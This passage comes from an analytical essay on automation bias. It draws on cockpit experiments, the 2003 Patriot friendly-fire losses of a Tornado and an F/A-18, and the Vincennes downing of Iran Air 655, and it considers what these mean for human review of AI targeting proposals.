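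With ten pilots in each group, the difference between one and four could easily be chance. By Fisher's exact test, a gap at least that large would arise about 30 per cent of the time if the design made no difference. How the pilots reached their choices is more informative. Nine of the ten who received the automatic proposal worked out more than one kind of route in detail, compared with five of the ten who only sketched. One of the nine drew a western route, rejected it because the forecast showed moderate turbulence over its last third, and then took the computer's route. In the debriefing he said he would prefer the western one.

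Layton and colleagues reject blind acceptance as an explanation because these pilots did look at alternatives. But when an alternative had a flaw, they went back to the proposal, which they examined less critically than the alternatives. A strike reviewer could make the same mistake by comparing three weapons, finding a drawback in two, and approving the software's choice without asking whether the software has identified the right building.

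In an earlier problem, what the pilots noticed depended on how they arrived at a route. Eighteen of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer took its detour, which passed fairly close to a storm. Only two of the ten who sketched their own routes chose that one, and six chose a route that stayed further away. The pilots who sketched had to zoom in on the turning point beside the storm to draw each leg, and could see how little room they would have if the forecast was wrong. The others mostly saw a finished line on a national map and thought it looked fine. Both routes were reasonable. Layton and colleagues had not predicted the difference, and admit that as designers they had overlooked the forecast's uncertainty much as the pilots had.

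Pilots who sketched their own routes, without computer-generated ones, also made mistakes. In another problem, four of these ten pilots chose a southern route into headwinds, which used about 3 per cent more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three of the sketchers had not looked at the wind map. Nineteen of the other 20 pilots chose the better northern route. On the flight to San Antonio, one sketcher drew a detour that would have burned 24 per cent more fuel than the western route.

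### Showing a condition or commanding an action

In 2001, Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder compared two kinds of display using pilots in simulated encounters with ice. A status display showed where the ice was and left the response to the pilot, while a command display told the pilot how to respond. The ice's location matters because ice on the wing and ice on the tail can call for opposite movements of the controls. Correct commands helped the pilots, but wrong information hurt their performance, and it did more harm on the command display than on the status display.

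A pilot who reads "ice on the tail" has to work out the response and may notice while doing so that the aircraft isn't handling as it should, whereas a pilot who reads "pull back" can simply obey. For a strike, a status display might read "vehicle, 12 metres long, warm engine, under netting". A command display might read "strike this launcher", which would leave out the observations that the reviewer could have questioned.

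Clegg's *Research*, an overview of his laboratory's work, describes a similar trade-off in visual search, which is closer to what an image analyst does. Visual cues helped people find targets quickly and accurately, but the most helpful kinds were so compelling that people followed them even when they were wrong. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the design philosophies of Airbus and Boeing and concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. It finds that different philosophies carry different risks and that none is necessarily perfect.

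### A second person at the console

Airliners carry two pilots partly so that one can catch the other's mistakes. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether a second person also helps against automation bias. They found that teams and people working alone were equally likely to miss events the automation did not flag and to follow its wrong instructions.

The participants were again students, 144 in all, working as 48 pairs and 48 solo crews. Skitka explains that one member of each pair flew and pressed all the buttons, while the other had to watch the same instruments and do two-digit multiplications, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Across all conditions, crews followed an average of 3.25 of six wrong instructions and missed 1.85 of six silent events. Both figures are lower than in the first experiment, so the percentages from any one of these studies are only approximate.

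The first of those figures gives a catch rate of 46 per cent. Two such people judging independently would together catch about 71 per cent. The pairs in the experiment showed no significant gain, perhaps because both members followed the aid or because each left some of the checking to the other. Skitka cites earlier research in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors on a watch-keeping task as people working alone.

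NASA ran a parallel test with pairs of professional pilots, who also made these errors. The test had no solo pilots for comparison, so it can't show whether a second professional helps. Neither test gave the second person separate evidence. A legal adviser who looks at the same label on the same screen is in much the same position as the student co-pilot. The adviser could get separate evidence by telephoning the unit that filed the field report.

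### Why people go along with a machine

In the earlier example, the software labelled a lorry carrying sacks of flour as a rocket launcher. The easiest way for a reviewer to approve that strike is to skip the video. Watching the video would take two minutes that she could spend on the next proposal. The software makes skipping it easy because she sees the label before she has looked at anything, and the label is usually right. Skitka told Aviation Today that people like to take short cuts.

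The student data only partly support this explanation. Students with the aid rated the task as just as difficult as students without it did, reported just as much effort, and were no better at keeping the symbol on the target. If the aid saved them effort, they neither noticed the saving nor used it to do better at the joystick task.

The reviewer may also open the video, see the sacks and defer to the machine anyway. People tend to obey authorities, and they may regard a computer as one because they think it knows more than they do. Aviation Today adds that self-doubt can have the same effect, since a pilot who hasn't been following events closely may assume he has missed something before he suspects the equipment. Yet the students underestimated their aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82 per cent when it was 94 per cent, and they still followed most of its wrong instructions.

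Sharing a task can also weaken a person's sense of responsibility for it. People clap less loudly in a group than alone, and Skitka argues that they may also make less effort when their teammate is a computer. Our reviewer might feel that the software has already identified the lorry and that her job is to check the paperwork. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions. The correlation was 0.66, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. However, they answered the questionnaire after the flights, so they may have been describing their behaviour rather than its cause.

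In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained automation bias mainly in terms of attention. A person can look at contrary evidence without taking it in. A reviewer who expects to see a launcher might watch video of men lifting heavy objects from a vehicle and take them for soldiers handling rockets. The log would show that she checked the video, even though her check did nothing to test the AI's proposal.

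Skitka tried to separate some of these explanations by having students make decisions in written scenarios. In one, 70 students imagined an airliner whose computer reported a fire in the first engine while the gauges showed that the second was failing. After learning how reliable each source was, they chose which engine to shut down. The average was 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer). The students mostly followed whichever source was more reliable.

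Skitka concludes that people in the flight task failed to consult the gauges, rather than reading them and discounting what they read. This counts against the idea that people simply defer to computers. It doesn't rule out that people looked at the gauges without taking in the readings, because a written scenario states the contrary reading in a way that is hard to overlook. Choosing on paper is also easier than flying with a joystick in one hand.

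In these scenarios, students also preferred action to inaction. In a version set in a nuclear power station, they leaned towards the computer when it recommended a shutdown and the gauges looked normal (average 0.36). They leaned towards the gauges when those indicated the need for a shutdown and the computer did not recommend one (average −0.38). Targeting software mostly proposes action, and the evidence against a proposal is usually a reason to hold fire. Some of what looks like automation bias in strike review may therefore be a preference for acting, which would persist if the same proposal came from a person.

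### Why a better machine may get less checking

A check is worth its cost if

chance the proposal is wrong × chance the check reveals it × harm avoided > cost of the check

As software improves, errors become rarer and each check brings less benefit. The harm from a mistaken strike still justifies checking for rare errors, but a tired reviewer relies on her experience rather than this calculation. If one proposal in 50 is wrong, she has a 36 per cent chance of reviewing 50 in a row without meeting an error. If one in 500 is wrong, the chance rises to 90 per cent, and on most days she will find nothing. She also gets little practice at recognising errors.

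Better software can then lead to more wrong strikes. In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 daily proposals were wrong, and reviewers caught 80 per cent of those, so 20 wrong strikes went ahead. If developers cut the number of wrong proposals to 40, but reviewers relax and catch only 40 per cent of them, 24 wrong strikes go ahead. A catch rate above 50 per cent would have kept the number below 20. If the developers got the number of wrong proposals below 20, there would be fewer wrong strikes than before even if nobody checked anything. These figures are illustrative, but they show the danger of software that is reliable enough for reviewers to relax but still makes too many errors to go unchecked.

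The student experiment can't show how fast checking declines, because its aid had only one level of reliability, but one result offers a hint. Students who thought the aid had given wrong instructions more often tended to follow fewer of them, with a correlation of −0.44. Skitka concludes the opposite, that students who found the aid most reliable made the fewest errors. But she measured how often students thought the aid had failed, so the negative correlation seems to mean that the more sceptical students did better. Their scepticism may be a result of doing better rather than the cause, since a student who catches more wrong instructions will also know of more.

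### From the cockpit to the strike cell

The aid in the student experiment failed 12 times in about 67 minutes, while an airline pilot may go for years without a false fire warning. If rare failures are harder to catch, the laboratory figures could overstate how well human reviewers catch errors. Targeting software may not yet be as reliable as cockpit fire warnings, however. One DASH tool gave valid recommendations only 70 per cent of the time, and errors that frequent might keep reviewers alert until a later version removed most of them.

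Mistakes in these experiments had no real consequences for the students or anyone else, and a reviewer who knows that a family may be in the building might well check more carefully. But high stakes can also make people more willing to act. In the nuclear scenario, students were more inclined to shut down the reactor when they read that leaving it running might release radioactivity, regardless of which source had raised the alarm or how reliable it was. An officer who fears that a launcher will kill his own soldiers may likewise act on weak evidence.

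The pilots who shut down an engine, and those who chose the gap between the storms, suggest that the results don't just reflect inattentive undergraduates. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices. But the figures of 41 and 65 per cent come from students doing a simple task while concentrating mainly on a joystick. They are not estimates for trained officers, who may have minutes for each target.

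The machines were also much simpler than today's. The students' aid indicated whether a needle was in the red, and the route planner searched for a path that met a few fixed limits. Clegg's laboratory has moved from simulated errors to the actual errors of an AI-driven aid, which is a more realistic test. An image classifier can make errors that look plausible to a person, such as mistaking a long lorry for a launcher, and these ought to be harder to catch than an instruction that contradicts a gauge.

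The students also knew that their gauges were always right. A strike reviewer has nothing so dependable. The video may be blurred and the field report may be mistaken, so it is sometimes reasonable to side with the software when they conflict with it. This makes automation bias harder to identify in a real strike, because investigators have to establish how reliable the contrary evidence was at the time.

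Pilots and strike reviewers both judge the world largely through displays. Mosier, in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, distinguishes correspondence (whether a judgement matches the facts) from coherence (whether the indications fit together). She argues that operators of advanced systems can achieve correspondence through coherence, and that this calls for analysis more than intuition. Checking for coherence works well if the indications have separate origins. If the software took the label, the map symbol and the population figure from the same wrong address, all three would agree, and a careful reviewer who compared them would find nothing wrong.

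## Why did Patriot crews shoot down friendly aircraft in 2003?

Patriot is the US Army's main weapon against aircraft and short-range ballistic missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the three men aboard. In both cases the software had reported an enemy missile where there was none. The evidence is less complete than in the laboratory experiments, because the military has kept the full reports secret and one battalion's data recorders were not working.

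### What the crew sees and can stop

A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a truck-mounted control station where two soldiers sit at screens. The software compares the flight path of each object on the radar with stored profiles, and the battery can send the object an identification friend or foe (IFF) query. An object that moves like a missile and doesn't answer may get a missile symbol. One of these symbols stands for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions and so threatens the battery.

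In *Blue On Blue*, the television reporter Robert Riggs (2004) describes what he saw while travelling with a Patriot battalion. A soldier selects a track with a joystick and starts identifying it. Pressing a tab shows more data, including whether the object is flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft. Staff in the battalion's command centre also see the tracks and can confirm them or give orders.

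In semi-automatic mode (Level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale), the battery fires only after an operator authorises it. In automatic mode (Level 6), it fires unless an operator halts the engagement. An operator can also abort a missile in flight.

In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. He argues that Safeguard's logic suited a nuclear war but not the lower, more crowded airspace where Patriot operates, because objects there are easier to confuse. When the army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode, but they used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 because a ballistic missile engagement is too fast and complex for a person to control each step. In Hawley's view, the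 army trusted the automatic mode too much after that war.

### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The main public account of its loss is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry. Ground staff had tested the aircraft's encrypted IFF reply, known as Mode 4, before the engines started. On the way home the crew checked that the IFF switches were set correctly. The pilot began his descent at about 18,000 feet.

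The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado descended, its flight path met the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and a symbol on the screen showed such a missile heading straight for the battery. The crew checked the track with identification friend or foe (IFF) and got no answer, so they fired in self-defence. Their missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly at 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March (22 March in Britain).

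The ministry's summary gives no other clock time. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) sets the actions of the aircraft and the battery side by side, which shows their approximate order but not the intervals between them.

The IFF query could have failed for two reasons. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit did not display, and found no firm evidence that it had answered any query during the mission. The battery also had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler, unencrypted reply that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used. The board called the missing codes a contributory factor, although loading them would have helped only if the Tornado could still reply in Mode 1.

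The battery also had limited information about other aircraft in the area. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The ministry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked largely alone, not that it fired automatically. The board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF if they had had more information.

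US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence. It concluded that the crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement, and blamed the misidentification on the aircraft's IFF failure, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board also found that the crew had complied with the rules, but it listed the rules themselves among eight contributory factors.

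### A minute or ten seconds

The engineer Mary Cummings wrote that Patriot operators had about ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. She dates the war to 2004, but both aircraft were lost in 2003. The British board found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had "about one minute to decide whether to engage", but Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) gives less than ten seconds for the same engagement.

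Neither source explains when its measurement starts. Both figures could be right if the minute ran from the first missile symbol to the last useful moment for firing, and Hawley counted only the final decision, but this is a guess that the public record doesn't settle. The difference matters because ten seconds is hardly enough to open the extra data, while a minute might have been enough to call the neighbouring battery.

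The crew could also have vetoed the launch only if the battery would otherwise have fired by itself. The ministry does not give the operating mode, and its statement that the crew launched the missile fits an approval at least as well as a missed veto. Hawley's account suggests automatic mode, since he writes that units afterwards put their launchers on standby so that the system could stay in automatic mode. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, called the operating protocol in the war "largely automatic" but did not distinguish between the two losses. It is therefore uncertain whether the crew that shot down the Tornado accepted a recommendation or let an automatic engagement proceed.

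### The F/A-18

The battery's operating mode is clearer in the second loss. A battery in automatic mode couldn't fire while its launchers were on standby; someone first had to return them to "ready". Commanders apparently wanted a second look before each engagement.

On 2 April, just after midnight by Riggs's account, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s near Karbala, returning to their aircraft carrier. A Patriot battery reported an Iraqi ballistic missile to the battalion's command centre, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, detected the same track and concluded that it was itself the target. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that the reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the missile was real.

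The tactical director, the officer in charge at the command centre, then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director only wanted to prepare for a shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the director either did not know this or forgot it. The first available launcher fired. According to Riggs's sources, two missiles had launched before the crew could check the track's speed, and their screens then showed a destroyed enemy missile.

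Central Command gave a different account, reported by The Washington Post, in which the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers violated standard launch procedures, though the public summary did not specify which. An army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missiles in flight. Hawley thought this unfair and attributed it to hindsight. Central Command's spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted.

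The accounts also differ over what the radar had detected. Central Command found that the crews had mistaken the aircraft for a missile. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference between radars and believes there was nothing where it appeared. The interceptor carried its own seeker, which searched for a ballistic missile, found none and locked on to White's aircraft. If Hawley is right, even a perfect IFF reply from White might not have removed the false track.

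The agreement between the two batteries and the command centre was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because interference or a shared software fault can produce the same false missile on several screens. The crews compared reports but could not tell whether the reports had a common source.

Between the two losses, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar. The Defense Science Board records that those who fired believed the battery was the enemy's. According to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, the Patriot had mistakenly tracked the fighter first. UPI (2003) reported that avoiding American Patriots was one of the main concerns in White's last email home.

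### Crews that held their fire

White's companion was still in the air. Riggs reports that another battery, about 100 miles to the south, saw the second F/A-18's track change from unknown to enemy ballistic missile. The battery's officers had orders to launch, but they had more time than the battery near Karbala and waited to examine the flight data, and they did not fire.

The next day, the screen at the battery that had shot White down showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to shoot, but its officers did not trust the display and did not fire. Riggs's sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft.

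These accounts come from unnamed soldiers, and the broken recorders make them difficult to check, but they suggest that Patriot crews did not simply believe whatever the screen showed. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks. Judging crews by their engagements alone can mislead, because it leaves out every false track they rejected. Two of the 11 American Patriot engagements, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. As an illustration, if 200 false tracks had required a decision and crews had fired on only two, they would have rejected 99 per cent of them. Nobody has published the true number of decisions, and some of the tracks appeared before the war.

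The army also had a warning before the invasion, when a Patriot unit in Jordan saw false tracks. An internal army report that Riggs cites found that nobody told the units supporting the marines in Kuwait. The manufacturer's trainer told soldiers there that he couldn't make the system reproduce false tracks for practice.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days.

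With so few enemy missiles and so many friendly aircraft, a large share of even an accurate classifier's alarms would be false. Suppose the software recognised all nine missiles and mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile. It would mislabel about four sorties, so about 31 per cent of its 13 missile labels would be wrong. At one error per 1,000 sorties, it would mislabel about 41, and 82 per cent of its missile labels would be wrong. If the enemy had instead fired 900 missiles, fewer than one label in 200 would be wrong at the lower error rate.

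These error rates are invented, but the numbers of missiles and sorties come from the board. A crew that expects a barrage has good reason to trust a missile symbol, but crews in Iraq had reason to be more suspicious of it, and their training did not teach them to adjust. The British board found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was fully trained but had practised recognising generic threats, not Iraqi ones or false alarms.

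### How much automation bias explains

Both losses had several causes, and some mattered more in one case than in the other. One way to compare the causes is to ask whether the aircraft would have survived without each one.

| Fault | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong classification by the software | Yes; the crew fired because of the missile symbol | Yes, though the false track may not have come from the aircraft |
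| IFF failure | Yes; the British board found that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement | Unclear, and perhaps not if the track was a phantom |
| Poor links to other sensors | More likely, according to the British board | Possible, but the batteries' own links strengthened the error |
| Training to fire early and trust the system | Probably, because a delay would probably have changed the classification | Possibly, if there was time to check |
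| Confusion about the operating mode | Unknown | Yes, on Hawley's account, unless the director had then decided to fire |

The Defense Science Board, more cautious, identified shortfalls in IFF, information sharing and how Patriot operated, but warned that the data were often insufficient to determine exact causes. Mode 4 IFF had already performed poorly in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the will and the money to fix it.

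Crews' deference to the system is harder to isolate as a cause. In 2004 the army commissioned a psychological review led by Hawley, whose team read the inquiry documents, interviewed people and watched crews train. He diagnosed automation bias, which he defines as unwarranted over-reliance on automation. He also warns against blaming the operators, because they worked in a culture that prized "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Earlier tests had shown that the software misclassified tracks, but the crews' training did not reflect this.

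The Tornado is a doubtful case under a narrower definition than Hawley's, one that requires a person to accept a machine's output in place of available evidence. The label, the heading and the lack of an IFF response all suggested a missile, and the crew made the check their procedures provided. Waiting for the aircraft's path to change would have given them the strongest contrary evidence. But they were isolated and believed a missile was about to hit them, so they had little reason to wait, and waiting was against their doctrine.

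The case for automation bias is stronger in the loss of the F/A-18, because the speed data could have contradicted the missile symbol. But the crew seem to have had only seconds to check it, and the launch order may have been an accident. The battalion also had intelligence predicting missile attacks with chemical warheads around Karbala, so a false alarm from a human lookout might also have led the crew to fire.

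Automation bias may help explain why nobody stopped the missiles, but it doesn't explain why the software reported an enemy missile or why the Tornado sent no IFF reply. A working reply would have prevented the Tornado shootdown even if the crew trusted the software too readily. The crew that shot down the F/A-18 might still have run out of time if they had doubted the software. Nobody can measure how much automation bias contributed, because there is no comparison with equally frightened soldiers who didn't see a computer's label.

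Hawley had reached much of his diagnosis before 2003, which counts in its favour. By his account, he wrote a paper in 1992 that warned the army against its reliance on automatic mode. After the shootdowns, a technical specialist on the army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq.

### When a crew adds nothing

Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automatic. To stop a wrong shot, an operator has to doubt the system's classification of the target, know which data could contradict it, find that data and act, possibly within seconds. Rote drills teach him to complete an engagement correctly, but not to question it. If he can only follow the drill, he will approve whatever the software proposes, and the battery will fire at the same targets as it would without him. American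 policy requires "positive human control", but Hawley complains that officials treat a "warm body" at the console as sufficient.

He seems to put this too strongly, because the crews who held their fire had come through the same training system and still examined the data or distrusted the display. The battery near Karbala may have learned from the loss of White's aircraft. If so, experience would be the remedy, but losing an aircraft is a terrible way to gain it.

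Hawley is not confident that training can solve the whole problem either. People are bad at watching a screen for hours while nothing happens, and crews must then make sense of an unfamiliar situation at once. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the review, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley no longer knows what "adequately trained" would mean for such work.

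Defenders of automation reply that missile defence leaves no time for manual control. Hawley accepts this for attacks by many ballistic missiles at once, which could overwhelm operators who insisted on approving each shot. He considers it a mistake to give the machine too little freedom, just as it is to trust it too much. The Defense Science Board also thought heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic system.

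The war gave an example of the drawback of manual control. After White's death, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing, even in self-defence, unless it specifically approved the engagement. Hawley considers this approval process too slow for most ballistic missiles and writes that the restriction effectively removed Patriot from combat. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody was killed while a battery waited for permission.

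The argument that crews had to act fast is weaker for the Tornado if the crew had a minute, especially since the British board thought a short delay would probably have changed the classification. The board also wanted criteria based on the weapons Iraq was known to have, which would have reduced false alarms without slowing the crew. The argument is harder to dismiss for the F/A-18, because a real missile on the same course could have killed the soldiers who waited to check it. Warning crews about false tracks beforehand and making it plain that "ready" meant "fire" would not have delayed them either.

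### What the army changed

The army replaced the standby arrangement with a control called Weapon Safe, which, when on, requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement (Hawley, *Not by widgets alone*, Armed Forces Journal, 2011). The army also revised the software and tried out a larger battalion command post, similar in concept to the combat information centre on a Navy cruiser. Instructors added cases like those of 2003 and showed trainees how to question the system's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change may be that the army now accepts that the system can be wrong.

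The British commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The ministry reported in 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations.

There is little evidence on whether the American changes worked, and most of it suggests they did not. Crews trained in 2005 and 2006 for an operational test of the new software and command post. Hawley, whose team took part, reported that simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". The crews had not met their training objectives before the test, so its results could not separate the effects of the new equipment from those of inadequate training.

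J. Michael Gilmore, the Pentagon's director of operational testing, later reached a similar conclusion, quoted in the Armed Forces Journal article, that Patriot required more expertise than the army's training standard provided. Hawley's team had meanwhile demonstrated, with good results, a course built on repeated practice with difficult cases. Units were able to buy the extra training equipment, but the army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team thought more important. It also kept moving soldiers to other jobs before they became proficient.

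In 2017 Hawley wrote that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, particularly when events did not follow the script. He gave no counts and had spent years urging the army to reform its training, so his account cannot show whether the rate had fallen.

Combat since 2003 doesn't show whether Patriot crews have improved. In March 2026 three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait, and U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the matter who suspected a Kuwaiti fighter, so the incident shouldn't be counted as a Patriot failure. A long run without Patriots shooting down friendly aircraft wouldn't prove that crews had improved either. The Air Force still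 held the authority to approve Patriot engagements when Hawley wrote in 2017, and a crew that needs outside permission to fire has fewer chances to make the mistake.

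## Why did the crew of the Vincennes shoot down an airliner?

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on its way from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai. All 290 people on board died. The ship's computers had tracked the aircraft correctly, whereas in the Patriot shootdowns fifteen years later the software reported enemy missiles where there were none.

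The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that connects a long-range radar to computers, displays and missile launchers. Tapes recorded the radar's measurements second by second and many of the crew's button presses, so investigators could compare the crew's memories with the data. The fullest account is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Rear Admiral William Fogarty wrote it, and his superiors General George Crist of Central Command and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added comments. All three men accept the taped data but differ over which mistakes mattered. They were judging their own military, so their conclusions about blame deserve more caution than their figures.

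### Seven minutes

Iran and Iraq were at war, and American warships were escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet had attacked the USS Stark by mistake, and American captains afterwards received revised rules stressing that they did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. Iranian fighters had flown from Bandar Abbas during a battle with American ships in April 1988. Iran had since moved F-14s there, and intelligence warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday.

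On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired on the Vincennes's helicopter. The cruiser and a frigate, the USS Elmer Montgomery, closed on the boats and opened fire at 10.13 local time. Flight 655 took off four minutes later, 27 minutes behind schedule, from an airfield that airliners shared with the Iranian air force.

| Local time | Distance (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) | Events on the Vincennes |
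|---|---|---|---|
| 10.17 | 47 | Just airborne | An operator labels the track "unknown–assumed enemy" |
| 10.20 | 34 | 6,160 | Operators report a military IFF reply and an F-14 |
| 10.21 | 29 | 7,000 | The ship tells headquarters it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 10.22 | 20 | 10,000 | The captain holds his fire |
| 10.23 | 16 | 11,230 | Soon afterwards, an operator reports that the aircraft is descending |
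| 10.24 | 10 | 12,950 | The first missile leaves the ship |
| 10.24 | 8 | 13,500 | The missile hits |

In the middle of this, a round jammed in the forward gun. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim its other gun, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the combat information centre, the darkened room where the crew watched their screens.

Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. He spent most of that time on the gunboats, which he considered the more immediate danger. Crist estimated that Rogers had less than a minute to decide about the aircraft. Rogers had held fire when it passed the 20-mile mark because the ship had detected no radar signals confirming that it was a fighter.

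### How an Airbus became an F-14

An operator, apparently following a standing instruction, labelled the aircraft "unknown–assumed enemy" as it crossed the coast. The identification supervisor then looked at the airline schedule, which listed Flight 655 as leaving at 9.50.

He also checked the aircraft's IFF reply. The airliner was sending a Mode III code, which both civil and military aircraft use. Mode II is for military aircraft, and Airbus had never delivered an airliner that could send it. But the supervisor's query device, which was separate from the main tracking system, showed a Mode II reply with a code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s.

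The Mode II reply most likely came from a different aircraft. To query a track, the supervisor had to set a "range gate", the distance from which the device accepted replies. He set it on Flight 655 as it left Bandar Abbas and didn't move it for almost 90 seconds, so the gate stayed over the airfield while the aircraft's symbol moved towards the ship. The weather that day was carrying signals unusually far, so a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas could have sent the reply. Fogarty's team could not confirm which aircraft sent it, but the main system never received a Mode II reply from Flight 655.

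The supervisor announced an F-14 over the ship's internal circuit, and another operator typed "F-14" beside the track on the large screen. An officer who saw the aircraft slowly climbing jumped up and called out that it might be a commercial flight. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, but nobody else in the room challenged the identification.

The crew's experience may have made the label easier to believe. In the month before, American ships in the Gulf had issued 150 challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. But ships mostly challenged aircraft that already looked suspicious, so these figures are a poor guide to whether a plane that had just left an airfield shared by military and civil aircraft was a fighter. Ten civil flights were due to leave Bandar Abbas that Sunday. The crew still had some reason to suspect a fighter, because few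 airliners take off into a gun battle and fighters from the same airfield had joined the previous battle.

### The descent that did not happen

The tapes show that the aircraft climbed steadily from take-off until the missile struck. But at about 15 miles, the operator who compiled the air picture began reporting that it was descending. He repeated this whenever the circuit was free and was reportedly shouting by the end. Three others supported him, though Crowe noted that they might not have reached the conclusion independently.

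Fogarty suggested as one possibility that the operator read out ranges and listeners mistook them for altitudes. At 12 miles the aircraft was at 12,370 feet, so "twelve, eleven, ten" would have sounded like a descent from 12,000 feet to 10,000. The operator remembered the missiles leaving when the aircraft was "10,000 feet at 10 NM", which fits a confusion of the two numbers.

A navy psychiatrist and a physiologist offered a different explanation, "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure what is happening may unconsciously reject or distort information that doesn't fit. The operator had no doubt that an F-14 was attacking, and an attacking F-14 would be expected to dive. Both explanations could be right, since a slip could have started the error and expectation could have kept anyone from questioning it.

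Expectation also affected how the crew interpreted accurate information. Flight 655 was well inside its assigned airway, which was 20 miles wide, but Rogers thought it suspicious that the aircraft was three to four miles from the centre line, because he had seen airliners keep to it. The ship detected no radar signals from the aircraft, but an F-14 can fly with its radar off. Both facts were weak evidence because each was compatible with an airliner as well as a fighter.

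Several of the crew later remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet. One said he couldn't get the figure out of his mind. Fogarty used the tapes to trace another man's memory of 7,800 feet to its probable source, a reading taken 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the aircraft was falling towards the sea. The airline pilots in Mosier's fire-warning experiment also "remembered" evidence that had not been there.

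Fogarty, Crist and Crowe disagree about how much the false reports of a descent mattered. Crist thought the last one might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that altitude alone would have settled the question, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked and only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision. But Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent. Rogers had already held his fire once for lack of confirmation, so it is plausible that a correct report of a climb would have made him hesitate again.

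### Why nobody answered the warnings

The crew treated the flight's silence as strong evidence that it was hostile. According to UPI (1988), the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) found that the Americans sent seven challenges on a military distress frequency that the airliner could not receive. An airliner was certain not to answer those challenges and an attacker was likely not to, so the silence was almost no help in telling them apart.

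The Vincennes sent three more warnings on the civil distress frequency, and a frigate, the USS Sides, sent one. Silence on this frequency was stronger evidence that the aircraft was not an airliner, because an airliner could have answered. On 8 June a British Airways flight had answered a challenge from another American ship and turned as instructed, which brought it dangerously close to another airliner.

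But the warnings from the Vincennes addressed an "unknown" or "unidentified" aircraft and gave a course, speed and position, so a pilot would have had to work out that they were meant for him. Only the warning from the Sides included the airliner's transponder code, and it came about 40 seconds before the missile struck, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Warning to Iran Jet Came Seconds Before Attack, Report Says*.

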